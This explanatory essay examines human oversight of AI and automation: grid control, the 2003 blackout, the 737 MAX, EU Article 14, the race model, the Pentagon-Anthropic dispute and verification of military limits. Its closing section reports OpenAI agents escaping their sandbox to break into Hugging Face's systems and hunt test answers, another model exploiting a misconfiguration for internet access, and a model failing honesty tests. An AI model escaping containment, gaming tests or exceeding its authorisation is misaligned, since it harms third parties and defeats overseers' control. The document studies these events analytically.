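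In power grids and water supply, AI mostly advises human operators. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists established and potential uses, such as spotting early signs of a fault, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and recommending actions to operators. Some local controllers also run small models for tasks such as balancing loads. Utilities typically use language models in their business offices, away from the equipment. In April 2025 Google announced that it would help PJM, the largest American grid operator, use AI to process applications to connect new power plants. These applications can take years, so having a person check the AI's work adds almost nothing to the wait.

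### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. AI played no part, but the blackout shows how supervision can fail when operators lose their information. According to the 2004 final report of a joint US-Canadian task force, alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working at 2:14 pm, and the operators did not know. The company's computer staff were dealing with failed servers but did not effectively tell the control room that it had lost its alarms.

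Over the next hour and a half, three major lines sagged into trees and shut down. Neighbouring grid operators phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted the calls because their own screens looked normal. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators were able to do this but did not know it was necessary.

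Just before 4:06 pm, a relay disconnected another major line that had no fault on it. The line was overloaded and its voltage was low, which the relay could not distinguish from a distant short circuit. The line's load shifted to other lines, whose relays disconnected them in turn, and most of the collapse was over within about seven minutes. Many of the relays worked as intended, protecting individual lines while the grid failed. A later study estimated that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City.

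Only after the disaster did American regulators approve a standard under which such relays must generally tolerate 150% of a line's highest seasonal rating, a form of human control through design. Engineers who plan to put AI on many parts of a grid therefore need to test how the parts behave together, because testing each one alone could miss the same kind of cascade.

The alarm failure has a simpler remedy. An empty list of alarms can mean either that all is well or that the software has crashed. Engineers can program the software to send a regular signal to a separate device, which alerts the operators if the signal stops. An AI monitor needs the same safeguard, and operators also need to know when its data is old or missing.

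### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty sensor activated it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people.

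The pilots could have used two switches to cut power to the motor that MCAS used. The day before, the same aircraft had the same problem, and its crew landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit helped them identify the switches. But a crew that did not know MCAS existed had to work out which switches to use amid several misleading warnings. A 2020 report by a US House committee found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

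Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the second crash, but that information alone did not prevent it. When MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew used the switches to cut the electric power. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface with the manual wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. A manual fallback must work in the conditions in which people will need it, and a test in calm conditions may not show whether it does.

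MCAS also lacked an adequate operating envelope, because Boeing had limited how far each activation could move the tail surface but not how often it could activate. The redesigned version compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the controls. These changes reduced the need for pilots to respond quickly and perfectly.

### The EU's oversight duty

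Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, sets out what overseers must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly
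- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state, using a button or similar procedure

Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context, so a person does not have to approve every action. An AI-based relay could probably comply if engineers could monitor it and take it out of service. The requirement for a safe state also addresses the chlorine pump problem. However, the article sets no response times or error rates, so an operator could have all the required functions and still react too late.

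For infrastructure, the duty covers AI used as a "safety component" in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission issued draft guidelines on this category in May 2026. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, to be covered the AI must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and its user must be an organisation officially designated as critical. The same software would not be covered at a smaller utility without that designation.

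The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives these examples, among others:

| High-risk under the draft | Not high-risk under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sensing pressure in a water system | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic without changing the lights |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Warning a control room about likely outages |

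A narrow category spares operators the cost of compliance for harmless forecasts, but the last example, an outage predictor, is doubtful. The Commission reasons that a false warning does not itself create an outage, and that the warning is only one of several precautions. This reasoning does not cover missed warnings. FirstEnergy's alarms also only informed people, and their failure contributed to a huge blackout. An outage predictor could become just as important if operators stopped looking for trouble themselves.

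The draft treats consumer products more strictly than infrastructure in one respect. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes an AI that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. The AI counts as a safety component even if its maker intends only to save fuel, because a failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. Yet the Commission excludes a program that forecasts grid imbalances because its link to harm is indirect, even though it accepts that the program's errors could affect grid stability.

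Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. One reason was the lack of technical standards to show companies how to comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

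McCann FitzGerald notes that infrastructure AI in use before December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Utilities often keep control equipment for decades, so a private company could run an exempt system long after its competitors have to comply.

### Guidance for industrial control

The guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is more practical but voluntary. CISA issued it in December 2025 with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It covers AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical equipment.

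The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models can produce plausible but false information. They also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. A strict reading of this advice would rule out much of what Google did. But CISA also suggests adding human intervention at points such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading. A person could then handle the exceptions while the AI makes routine adjustments.

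CISA recommends that operators first ask whether they need AI, as an established technology may do the job. If they use AI, they should test it away from live equipment and set thresholds at which conventional automation or manual control takes over. They should also be able to disable AI features that a supplier has built into a device. The equipment can send data to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back, which makes it harder for a hacker to reach the controls through the AI. This works for an AI that only gives maintenance advice, but one that sets pump speeds needs a way to send instructions.

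Staff should learn to check the AI's output against an independent source, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses. A technician can put a hand on a pump that the AI reports as healthy and feel it shaking. FirstEnergy's operators lacked this kind of evidence, and collecting it costs very little where staff are already on site.

### Which decisions can wait

Critics say human oversight sacrifices the efficiency that people adopt AI to gain. The size of the loss depends mainly on how quickly each decision has to be made.

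| Decision | Time available | Where people can exercise control |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a faulty line | About 0.1 seconds | Design, settings and testing |
| Adjust data-centre cooling | Minutes | Limits, monitoring and an exit |
| Cut demand on an overloaded grid | Minutes to an hour | A decision by operators, with automatic protection as a last resort |
| Repair a generator | Days or weeks | Approval of each repair |

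CISA gives a fictional example of a program meant to predict generator failures 30 days in advance and reduce downtime by 25%. If an engineer takes a whole day to check a warning, 29 days remain for the repair, so this kind of review sacrifices almost none of the benefit. The check could also prevent the company from replacing a good part.

Requiring human approval before the relay acts would eliminate its benefit, because the damage would occur before anyone could respond. The delay would make people less safe and the grid less efficient. Human approval would also be too slow for controlling the magnetic coils in a fusion experiment.

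Cooling lies between these extremes. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If an operator spends three minutes checking each one, the checks take 14.4 hours a day and cost $720 at $50 an hour. Suppose the site would otherwise use one megawatt for cooling and the AI saves 30% of that. At $80 per megawatt-hour, it saves $576 a day, which is less than the cost of checking every decision. If the operator instead checks ten unusual decisions a day, the checks cost $25 and most of the saving remains.

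A much larger site could afford to check everything, because it would save more with the same number of decisions. But the operator would probably stop paying attention long before the 288th decision. Tight limits and a few well-chosen alarms would give better control for less money.

The objection therefore holds for approval of frequent or very fast actions, but not for supervision in general. Limits tight enough to return the site to conventional control 5% of the time would reduce a 30% saving to 28.5%. Engineers can widen the limits as they collect evidence, which Google intended to do.

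### What manual fallback costs

Being able to turn off AI control is useful only if something else can run the equipment. Conventional automation is a cheaper fallback than human operators, because it doesn't require extra staff to be always on duty. The utility must still maintain the conventional controller, test it and keep its settings up to date. It must also ensure that the AI never runs the plant so close to its limits that the conventional controller could not handle a sudden switch.

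Using people as the fallback costs more. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or about five employees, allowing for holidays and training. At $100,000 each, they cost $500,000 a year. The AI in the cooling example saves about $210,000 a year, which would not cover a crew whose only job was to stand by. A power company that already staffs its control room would mostly pay for extra training.

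People also lose skill and attention when a machine does the work, so they need to practise. If operators ran the cooling without AI one day a month, they would lose about 3% of the savings, and the 30% reduction would become 29%. Practice on a grid is harder to arrange because a mistake could cut off customers. Simulators can help, even with rare emergencies that nobody would create on purpose, but they are expensive and may not include the fault that eventually occurs.

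In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. A utility that had automated its substations and dismissed those crews would have saved their wages every year, but would have had no quick way to restore power while its control system was compromised.

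## Pressure from rivals and buyers to loosen control

Armies and AI developers have rivals, so a human check that is only a slight burden while everyone keeps it can lose them a battle or a contract once a rival drops it. A power company faces less of this pressure. It has to pay repair crews to stay on standby, but its customers can seldom switch to a cheaper company that has dismissed its crews.

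Suppose that two armies use similar drones to shoot down each other's aircraft, and that a person confirms each target, which takes two seconds. These invented figures show what might happen over 100 encounters:

| | A's wins | B's wins | A's mistaken attacks | B's mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the check | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A drops it | 70 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Both drop it | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 |

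While both armies keep the check, neither loses any wins because of it. Army A then gains 20 wins by dropping it, and army B can recover them only by dropping it too. Once both have dropped it, they have as many wins as before and five times as many mistakes. They would have done better if both had kept the check, but neither army can ensure that alone.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out the logic of a more extreme race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

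- Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
- Safety slows a team down. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.
- A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* stands for enmity. It is 0 if the team does not mind who wins, and 1 if losing seems as bad as a disaster.

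Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the next by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. That would give it a payoff of almost *s* − *d*, while losing would give it *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore gains by cutting safety if

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader's best choice is the highest safety level that does not provoke this, which is *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can take every precaution without provoking this.

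More competitors can make the race more dangerous. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, two teams that don't know even their own capabilities each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five such teams each choose 0.2. Knowledge of capabilities can also increase the danger. If the two teams know both their own and each other's capabilities, the winner's average safety falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, because the contest is often close.

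These results depend on strong assumptions: one winner takes the whole prize, a disaster hurts everyone equally, safety always slows a team down, and teams choose only once and cannot make binding agreements. In practice, a careful team may find a fault early and avoid months of delay, and a team that sees a rival neglecting safety can respond, for example by complaining to a regulator or offering a deal.

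### Where the model fits

Autonomous weapons fit the model best, because speed can decide an encounter. The temptation to skip precautions may be stronger than in the model, since many victims of a mistaken attack are civilians and the army that made the mistake suffers only part of the harm. However, a war has many encounters instead of one prize, and some precautions help an army win, such as those that keep a drone from attacking friendly aircraft.

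Competition gives a state little reason to loosen human control over nuclear launch, since a mistaken launch would probably bring retaliation against its own cities. This may help to explain why the United States has promised human control over nuclear use while resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Competition has more effect on the earlier stages of a nuclear decision. If one state deploys faster missiles, its rival has less time to assess a warning and more reason to let AI do the assessment.

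In biology, the race is mostly between AI companies. Scientists may leave a developer with a strict filter for a competitor with a lax one, while an epidemic would harm everyone, much as in the model. But most customers never ask about viruses, so the developer would lose only some of its sales. The commercial pressure to loosen the filter is therefore weaker than it would be in a race for a single prize.

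The argument that rivals and buyers push companies to loosen control applies least to infrastructure. Most people cannot choose their water supplier, and regulators often let utilities recover the cost of safety equipment through their prices. An operator whose plant fails also bears much of the loss. But the companies that sell AI to utilities do compete, so a utility has to decide which safeguards it needs before it compares prices.

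### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A buyer can also create this pressure by preferring suppliers that set fewer conditions. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

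In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* quotes his memorandum as stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably a model follows human intentions, so Hegseth was openly willing to give up some of that reliability for speed.

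Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. He called its concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, excluding it from military work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

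Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Keeping the two restrictions had put far more than the original $200 million at risk. Anthropic said it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

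### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Temporarily blocked the first designation and Trump's order |
| 8 April | Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | California | Struck down the first designation |
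| 25 September | Washington, D.C. | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

The California judge, Rita Lin, wrote in March that if the Pentagon had security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The government appealed, Axios reported in *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026), but Lin's final judgment in August replaced her temporary order.

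In that judgment Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law behind the first designation concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The company could not alter a model once the military had deployed it. A senior official had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin did not give Anthropic everything it asked for, and she accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

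The Washington judges interpreted the second law more broadly, as not requiring bad intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. They thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to work during an operation. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

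Lin's account makes both incidents look less serious. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the operation. But the Washington judges asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, which is much easier to establish than whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything.

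The judges also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the Washington majority attributed the designation to the failed negotiations, not to Anthropic's criticism. The law firm considers that explanation inconsistent with Lin's findings and warns that the ruling could expose other suppliers that set conditions on their products.

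On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but this one may have a better chance than most, because in three major cases since 2018 the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

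Lin's permanent order in California remained in place with no further action, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, published after the September ruling. Because that order does not remove the second designation, military contractors may still have to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

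### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove the head of an AI company. Officers also need to know in advance that their tools will work. If a dozen suppliers each had a list of forbidden uses, planners would have to check every operation against every list. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had expected a call in real time whenever the department wanted an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such restrictions create.

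Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. Amodei told the department that the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A developer can set such limits without trying to command the army, just as an engineer can certify a bridge for cars but not for tanks. The developer may know about weaknesses that an officer would discover only in combat, and meaningful control requires somebody with that knowledge to act on it.

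This argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic judged that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, a technical claim the department could test. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more information than the user intended, but also that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote the existing laws. Whether the law should permit such surveillance is a political question, and an elected government has a better claim to answer it than a supplier does.

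However, the legislature is also part of an elected government. Rosen points out that the department's rules on autonomous weapons are internal policy, not statute, and that a private contract is a poor substitute for public rules. A law limiting autonomous weapons would answer the government's objection to unelected executives and bind every supplier equally. Until Congress passes one, the two arguments are largely compatible, because a supplier can refuse a use it thinks its product is unfit for and the military can buy from another supplier. It is harder to say whether the military may also punish the supplier for refusing.

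### What other developers accepted

The Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's rivals. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the action against Anthropic. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause but reportedly obtained restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and a prohibition on directing fully autonomous weapons. According to Rosen, other reported safeguards include running the models only in the cloud and placing OpenAI engineers with security clearance inside the Pentagon. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard in February.

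OpenAI has not published its full contract, so it is hard to know how much these restrictions add. If they forbid some lawful uses, the department gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic. If they only repeat current law and policy, they may stop working when the government changes its policy. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal. Cloud-only access could itself be a useful control, because a drone with a jammed radio link cannot use a model on a distant server.

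The sequence resembles the example of the two armies. Anthropic would have lost much less by refusing if every capable developer had insisted on the same terms. Once a competitor was ready to sign, the department could exclude Anthropic and still have an advanced model.

### Demand for autonomous forces

Demand for military autonomy is likely to grow. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). It is meant to bring the armed services' separate drone programmes under one headquarters. Officials want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Creating the command requires legislation, but the officials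 wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

This is good evidence that the Pentagon wants unmanned weapons in large numbers, but weaker evidence that it wants to take people out of decisions, since a remotely piloted drone is also unmanned. Large numbers do make human approval harder to keep, though. Flying 10,000 drones with one pilot each takes 10,000 pilots. Having each person supervise 50 drones cuts that to 200 people, but leaves each of them very little time to examine any single attack.

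The command's mission also includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. Assigning a trained pilot to every drone raises costs, so a commander under pressure to save money has another reason to rely on supervision, as the April 2026 targeting doctrine already does.

### A promise to pause

Commercial rivals, like military ones, can create pressure to loosen control. When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk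 reports.

The change closely matches the race model, in which the leading team's safety depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic can argue that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful developers carried on, and that it would have less influence over them if it fell behind. The argument is reasonable, but every developer in a close race could make it, and if they all did, none would pause. The revised policy also gives other developers less reason to pause, because they can no longer count on Anthropic to do the same.

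The revised Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on the day Hegseth met Amodei, but this does not show that the Pentagon caused the change. The policy governs how Anthropic develops and releases models, while the dispute was about how the military could use them. In the same week, Anthropic gave up one limit because of its competitors but kept two others despite pressure from the Pentagon, so competition evidently does not weaken every commitment equally.

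### What could hold a common limit in place

If each side drops a check mainly because it fears the other will, an agreement to keep the check could benefit both. Each side would then need some way to discover cheating before the cheating puts it at a serious disadvantage. In past arms control, this was much easier when inspectors had something to count.

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases and stayed outside a missile factory in each country to check what left it. Missiles are large, which makes them hard to hide, and because the treaty banned a whole class of them, finding even one hidden missile would have proved a violation.

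The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no comparable system of inspection, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. A shared interest in avoiding epidemics did not prevent the programme. But the convention gave other governments a clear rule to invoke when defectors revealed it.

Even an agreement that most members obey can weaken when a threatening neighbour stays outside it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Better inspection of members would not have solved that problem. A limit on autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty if the states most likely to use them stayed out.

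### Why human control is hard to inspect

An inspector checking for human control over software has much less to count than one checking a missile force. The same drone can wait for approval or attack by itself, depending on a setting that an engineer can change in minutes. An army could install a different version of the software the same day an inspector examined the approved one. People on the ground can't tell from watching an attack whether anybody authorised it.

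Armies also have good reason to keep their software secret, because an adversary who saw the code might learn how to deceive or disable the weapon. Even a complete record of approvals would not show that control was meaningful, because an officer who glances at a target for a few seconds leaves the same electronic signature as one who studies it carefully. Herbert Lin's doubt that anyone could verify a limit on AI in nuclear command therefore applies to most other military software as well.

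One answer is to inspect records of attacks instead of code. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep secure records of each attack and the human decisions behind it. The method relies on a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone.

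An army could send a hash of its record of each attack to an international body soon after the attack and keep the record secret. If somebody later questioned the attack, the army would show the record to inspectors, who would recalculate its hash and compare it with the one they held. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the army submitted its hash.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the records. Suppose an army has submitted hashes for 1,000 attacks, and 50 of the records contain no human approval. If inspectors choose 50 records at random, they have about a 93% chance of finding at least one violation. If only ten records lack an approval, the chance falls to 40%. An army that broke the rule often would probably be caught, though one that broke it only a few times might not be.

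However, a hash protects a false record as well as a true one. An army could invent an approval before submitting the hash, or leave an attack out. Inspectors could compare the records with satellite images, wreckage and operators' testimony, which would make large-scale cheating harder. They could also check how many attacks each operator approved in an hour. If one person supposedly approved 600, inspectors could tell without the source code that the review was inadequate.

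Inspectors can also look for physical signs, such as whether a weapon has a radio link and whether a control station gives its operator enough information to judge a target. They could monitor the large data centres that train the most capable AI models. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that specialised chips could save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could later check what the chips had been used for. This might help enforce a limit on developing a dangerous capability, but it would not show whether a person approved a particular attack.

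Limits need stronger verification when a state would gain more by cheating. A state has little reason to automate nuclear launch in secret, so a promise not to may hold even if it is weakly verified. Secretly removing human approval from thousands of drones could win a battle, so rivals will want stronger evidence. Agreements on the area, duration and number of attacks may be easier to check than agreements on human judgement, because a drone found far outside its permitted area is evidence of a violation.

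### Sharing reports of failures

States can also share information about accidents without opening their software to inspection. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of accidents that might cause a nuclear explosion, and of unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems. Both had an interest in preventing an accident from looking like an attack, so neither had to trust the other's general intentions.

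A similar agreement for AI could require a state to report quickly if an autonomous weapon left its permitted area or a warning program falsely reported an attack. The state could describe what happened without revealing the code. Other states might then fix the same fault in their own systems. They might also be less eager to copy a rival's weapon if they knew how often it failed.

An honest report can embarrass whoever makes it or reveal a weakness to an enemy. Civil aviation reduces this problem with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. American pilots and other aviation staff can avoid some penalties for unintentional violations by reporting them promptly. An AI regulator could offer developers similar protection for prompt reports and punish them for hiding serious incidents.

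Such a rule is easier to enforce on companies than on states, because a government can fine a company or stop it from selling its product. The government can also require the same biological safeguards of every developer in its market, so that none loses customers by being the only careful one. Foreign developers that sell in that market would have to comply too, but the government would have little power over a foreign model that anyone can download.

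## Whether control must reduce the benefits of AI

When a rule binds every developer, careful developers don't lose business to less careful competitors, but their customers may still lose some of AI's benefits. The overall loss depends on how much of AI's benefit comes from dangerous uses and how often controls also restrict harmless ones.

### Adding up the loss

Let *s* be the share of AI's total benefit that comes from high-consequence uses, *k* the part of that benefit which control removes, and *f* the part of all other benefit which control removes by mistake. Then

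share of benefit lost = *s* × *k* + (1 − *s*) × *f*.

Suppose that high-consequence uses provide 1% of the benefit, that control removes half of this, and that it mistakenly removes 0.1% of everything else. The loss is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. These inputs are hypothetical, because nobody has measured them. The result changes quickly as *f* rises:

| *f* | Lost from high-consequence uses | Lost from other uses | Total loss |
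|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 10.4% |

Once *f* passes about 0.5%, most of the lost benefit comes from harmless uses. If *f* stayed at 0.1%, banning every high-consequence use would reduce the benefits by only 1.1%. A strict but narrow control can therefore reduce the benefits less than a mild one that often restricts harmless uses.

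The share *s* may also be much larger than 1%. Someone who expects new medicines to be AI's greatest benefit might put it at 20%, because the models most useful for biology may also be the most dangerous. If control removed half of that value, the loss would be 10% even with no mistakes elsewhere. *f* measures value, not the number of requests, so the false refusals that biologists met in 2026 may have removed more value than their small share of all requests suggests.

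### When the loss is worth accepting

A control is worthwhile if

benefit lost < fall in the chance of disaster × cost of the disaster.

Suppose AI brings benefits of $1 trillion a year and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. A 0.6% loss of benefits is $6 billion a year, so the control is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by more than 0.06 percentage points, for example from 0.1% to 0.03%. If *f* is 5%, the loss is about $55 billion and the chance must fall by about 0.55 points. If the chance was only 0.1% before the control, even a perfect control would not be worthwhile, because it could cut the chance by only 0.1 points.

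People should also apply the test to each control separately. For example, the $6 billion might pay for two controls. The first costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of disaster by 0.09 percentage points, which is worth $9 billion. The second costs $4 billion and cuts it by another 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $1 billion. The package passes the test, but dropping the second control would increase the total net benefit by $3 billion.

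People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about AI, because they put very different numbers into it. In November 2026 Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "near zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems less than four months earlier. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the same break-in a "significant loss of control" and warns that similar events could happen in financial markets. More facts about the break-in would probably not settle the disagreement because, as Exame points out, measuring such failures helps engineers build protections but doesn't show how likely a future catastrophe is.

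It is just as hard to agree on how bad a disaster would be. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent future generations from existing, and people disagree about whether the latter is a further loss. Some people also doubt that control would reduce the danger at all, since a restriction in one country may only move the work to another.

How much risk seems acceptable also depends on who decides. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the same model, selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. Company leaders might therefore choose less control than the public would, even if they estimated the risks honestly.

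### What OpenAI's failures cost in 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a partial test of the claim that AI without human control will bring little benefit because people will not rely on it.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents got around the controls that separated them from the internet and from each other, then broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for answers to the test. An internal research model was responsible for most of this. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that these safeguards could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also found that its existing monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

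OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, so OpenAI paused again. It resumed training without internet access on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

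In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised.

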